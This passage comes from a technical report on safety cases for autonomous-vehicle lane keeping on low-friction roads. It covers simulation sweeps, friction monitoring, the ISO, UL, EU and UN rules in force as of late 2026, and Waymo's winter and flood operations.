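| The car runs the controller that the developer tested | Software records | Retraining or an update |

Gradients show which errors to combine in the simulations, and they suggest concentrating track tests on friction values near 0.5, where the margin is smallest and changes fastest. They are not direct evidence for any of the assumptions above.

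The sweep includes all three errors and tests friction values from 0.5 to 1.0 in steps of 0.05. In this example, the margin's sensitivity never exceeds 1.6 m per unit of μ, so between tested values the margin can be at most 0.04 m below the nearest result. For a neural network, someone would have to prove such a bound. A failure search then looks for worse combinations of speed, load, stiffness and starting position. Any failure within the claimed conditions defeats the claim, but finding none adds only modest confidence.

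For the simple controller, a single drive with the lowest friction and stiffness and the highest speed again covers all the others. Published proofs do not yet cover a learned steering controller on tyres that can saturate, so a developer with such a controller would have to rely on the sweep and the search. The safety case should state this.

The track tests also cannot rule out occasional large simulator errors. Even if the simulator overstates the margin by no more than 0.25 m in all 59 paired drives that the previous section called for, it could still overstate the margin by more than that on one drive in 20. Reducing that to one in 10,000 by the same method would take about 30,000 paired drives. The developer therefore needs other reasons to believe that large errors are rare, such as knowing what caused the largest errors in the tests.

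The greatest remaining risk may come from roads that the claim excludes. Suppose one bend in 10,000 is unexpectedly too slippery for 16 m/s, and the car fails to recognise one in 20 of these. The car then leaves its lane on one bend in 200,000, even if the claim about friction of at least 0.5 is true.

### Recognising a slippery road in time

A car that detects lower friction can slow down. If its speed planner may use a fraction k of the available grip, the permitted speed is

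$$v = \sqrt{k\,\mu g R}$$

With k = 1 this is the limiting speed, which leaves no safety margin.

| Assumed friction | Limiting speed | Speed at 65 percent of grip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 20.0 m/s | 16.1 m/s |
| 0.50 | 19.8 m/s | 16.0 m/s |
| 0.30 | 15.3 m/s | 12.4 m/s |
| 0.20 | 12.5 m/s | 10.1 m/s |

The car has to slow down before the bend. Slowing from 16 to 12.4 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes 26 m. The car travels another 16 m for each second it takes to recognise the surface and start braking.

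A late estimate is much less useful because braking in the bend uses grip that the tyres need for cornering. The next table shows how long a car using all its grip to turn takes to cross the lane edge from the middle of the lane.

| Speed in the bend | μ = 0.3 | μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 0.9 s | 0.75 s |
| 18 m/s | 1.2 s | 0.9 s |
| 16 m/s | 2.6 s | 1.2 s |

A lower normal speed therefore also gives the car more time when its monitoring fails.

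The friction estimate has to be accurate as well as early. With all three errors and the 0.25 m allowance, the margin at 16 m/s reaches zero at about μ = 0.44. The car can therefore overestimate friction by about 0.06 before the safety argument no longer holds, and possibly by less, because the gap between simulation and reality may grow on slippery roads. Estimates based on the car's own motion are rarely that accurate in gentle driving. The monitor should therefore also use cameras, weather reports and data from other cars, and it should use a lower friction value when its data are old or missing.

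This caution slows the car. A 90-degree bend with an 80 m radius is 126 m long, and driving it at 12.4 m/s instead of 16 m/s takes about two seconds longer. That delay is small for one bend, but a car that always assumes ice would be slow everywhere and could lead other drivers to overtake riskily.

False alarms are a bigger problem if the car stops at every alarm than if it slows down. Suppose one bend in 500 is slippery, and the monitor detects 99 percent of these but also raises an alarm on 1 percent of good bends. Only about one alarm in six is then correct. Slowing down is a reasonable response to such alarms, but stopping would often block the road for no reason.

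### What the standards require

Three standards cover different parts of this argument. ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise without any fault in the system, for example because a sensor or an algorithm cannot handle a road condition. Developers must identify conditions that can trigger dangerous behaviour, such as ice that the car misclassifies as a wet road, reduce the resulting risks, and look for unknown hazardous scenarios.

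ISO/PAS 8800, which applies to artificial intelligence in road vehicles, covers the safety requirements for a learned component, the data used to train and test it, the errors it could make, and monitoring after release. For a steering network, the developer would have to show that the data adequately represent slippery roads, or restrict where the car may drive.

UL 4600 requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product. It sets no minimum test mileage, so the developer must justify the claims and the evidence. The safety case must cover what happens when the vehicle leaves its operational design domain. The developer must also define safety performance indicators, which are measurements that show whether the safety case's assumptions still hold in use. For the lane-keeping claim, one indicator could be how often the car uses more than 70 percent of its estimated grip.

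None of the three prescribes a friction limit or a gradient calculation. In the talk *Sensitivity Analysis within the Prospective Safety Integrity Framework*, Werling, who works on safe system design at BMW, points out that ISO 21448 does not mention sensitivity analysis, although the method is particularly relevant to the risks that the standard covers. According to the talk's summary, BMW identifies hazardous scenarios and simulates them because driving alone would not provide enough data. Developers then examine how sensitive the estimated risk is to uncertainties in the model. This shows them which components to improve and which assumptions need more evidence, much as the gradient table did for the lane-keeping claim. The summary is a company statement and contains no results, so it is evidence that BMW sees a use for the method but not of how well the method works.

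### EU and UN rules in December 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) contains the EU's technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles that operate in a predefined area or on a predefined route, and for automated valet parking. Manufacturers using the EU's small-series scheme may register up to 1,500 vehicles of one type a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for lifting this limit, starting with valet parking at no more than 30 km/h. It does not change the rules on the credibility of simulation.

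The manufacturer sets the boundaries of the operational design domain, and the car must detect when it leaves them and anticipate this where it can. The regulation lists rain, snow and fog among the conditions the car must recognise, but not friction. However, the test site must match the design domain in characteristics such as its friction value, and the car's strategy for a poor road surface may include a lower top speed.

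At the boundary of its domain, the car must come to a safe stop, and it should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s². On ice with μ = 0.2, the tyres could supply only half of that deceleration, and stopping from 16 m/s would take at least 65 m. The tests must also confirm that the car does not block its lane by stopping too often.

A developer who ends the domain at μ = 0.5 would therefore need the car to stop whenever it detects a value of 0.4. Extending the domain to 0.3 would let the car continue at 12.4 m/s, but the developer would have to support a second claim. At μ = 0.3 and that speed, the simple model gives a margin of 0.71 m with the tyre stiffness of a dry road. If the stiffness falls as much as Svendenius measured for a winter tyre braking on snow, the margin drops to 0.18 m, so evidence from asphalt would not be enough to support that claim.

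Authorities may use simulation, track tests and road tests, but they cannot approve a vehicle on simulation alone. They must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests, including a lane-keeping test of at least five minutes. For conditions these tests do not cover, the manufacturer must show that the car remains under safe control. Sweeps and proofs could help show this.

The manufacturer must also show that the simulation is credible. This includes documenting its assumptions, limits and sources of uncertainty, and justifying the difference tolerated between simulated and real results. Verification consists of checking the code and calculations and analysing sensitivity. A friction gradient that agrees with finite differences would be part of verification, but it would not replace validation against real drives. The assessment ends by defining the range of uses for which the simulation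 may support approval.

The corresponding UN rules are not yet in force. The UN's vehicle forum approved the text of UN Regulation 185 in June 2026, and a formal notice issued on 30 July gives countries six months to object (United Nations, 2026). The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave an earlier estimate of about a month.

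According to UN News, manufacturers will have to meet strict credibility criteria for virtual testing, demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and monitor its performance after release. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

A parallel Global Technical Regulation is meant for countries with other approval systems, including the United States. The proposal requires a safety case and a combination of virtual, track and road tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each country still has to decide how to bring such a regulation into national law after the UN forum establishes it. In June 2026, delegates also considered an amendment that would make manufacturers document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation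 tools, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Winter roads and flooded streets

In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, describes how it prepares for winter. The company reports tens of thousands of miles of driving in snow, closed-course tests that include losing traction on ice, and large-scale simulation. Its software distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal road, and the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. Cars also share information about conditions with other Waymo cars in the same city.

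These are what the argument above needs, particularly the sharing. But the company's statement gives no friction thresholds, error rates or test results, so an outsider cannot judge how early or how reliably the cars recognise ice.

Some roads are dangerous without being especially slippery. Waymo paused its San Francisco service on 18 November 2026 after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026) reports that the company had been tracking the storm and had reduced its fleet before the pause.

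A friction value would not have described this hazard. A car creeping through standing water needs very little sideways force, so even a road with μ = 0.5 has ample grip for it. The hazard depends on how deep the water is, what lies beneath it, and whether the car can get out again. Slowing down is the sensible response to ice, but it does not make deep water passable, and a car that stops in a flooded junction blocks other traffic. The lane-keeping claim could be true on such a street and still be irrelevant to the risks of getting stuck or blocking the junction.

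The safety case therefore needs a separate condition for flooding, and the best response may be to keep the cars off the road. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that Waymo did this a few days later, pausing its service from 23 November because of forecasts of severe storms and unusually high tides.

### Road statistics or models?

The flood is a good argument for relying on road statistics. Real driving includes hazards that nobody thought to simulate, and measuring a crash rate does not require choosing the right tyre model. We would have learned nothing about flooded junctions from a proof covering every friction value from 0.5 to 1.0.

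The main argument for using models is that fleets drive few miles in rare conditions. If a fleet drives n miles without a serious crash, the 95 percent upper limit on its serious crash rate is about 3/n per mile. After 50,000 miles in snow without a serious crash, the true rate in snow could still be as high as one in about 17,000 miles. More miles on dry roads would not lower that limit, and a major software update might make the old miles invalid as evidence. Simulation can test each new version on an icy bend thousands of times before anyone rides in a car that uses it.

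Road data are probably most useful here for checking the model's assumptions. A developer may need years of fleet data to measure the rate of rare crashes on ice, but can learn much sooner how often friction falls below 0.5, how often the monitor raises false alarms, and how much grip the cars use in bends. If cars that should use at most 65 percent of their grip regularly use 80 percent, the developer can lower their speed before one of them leaves its lane.
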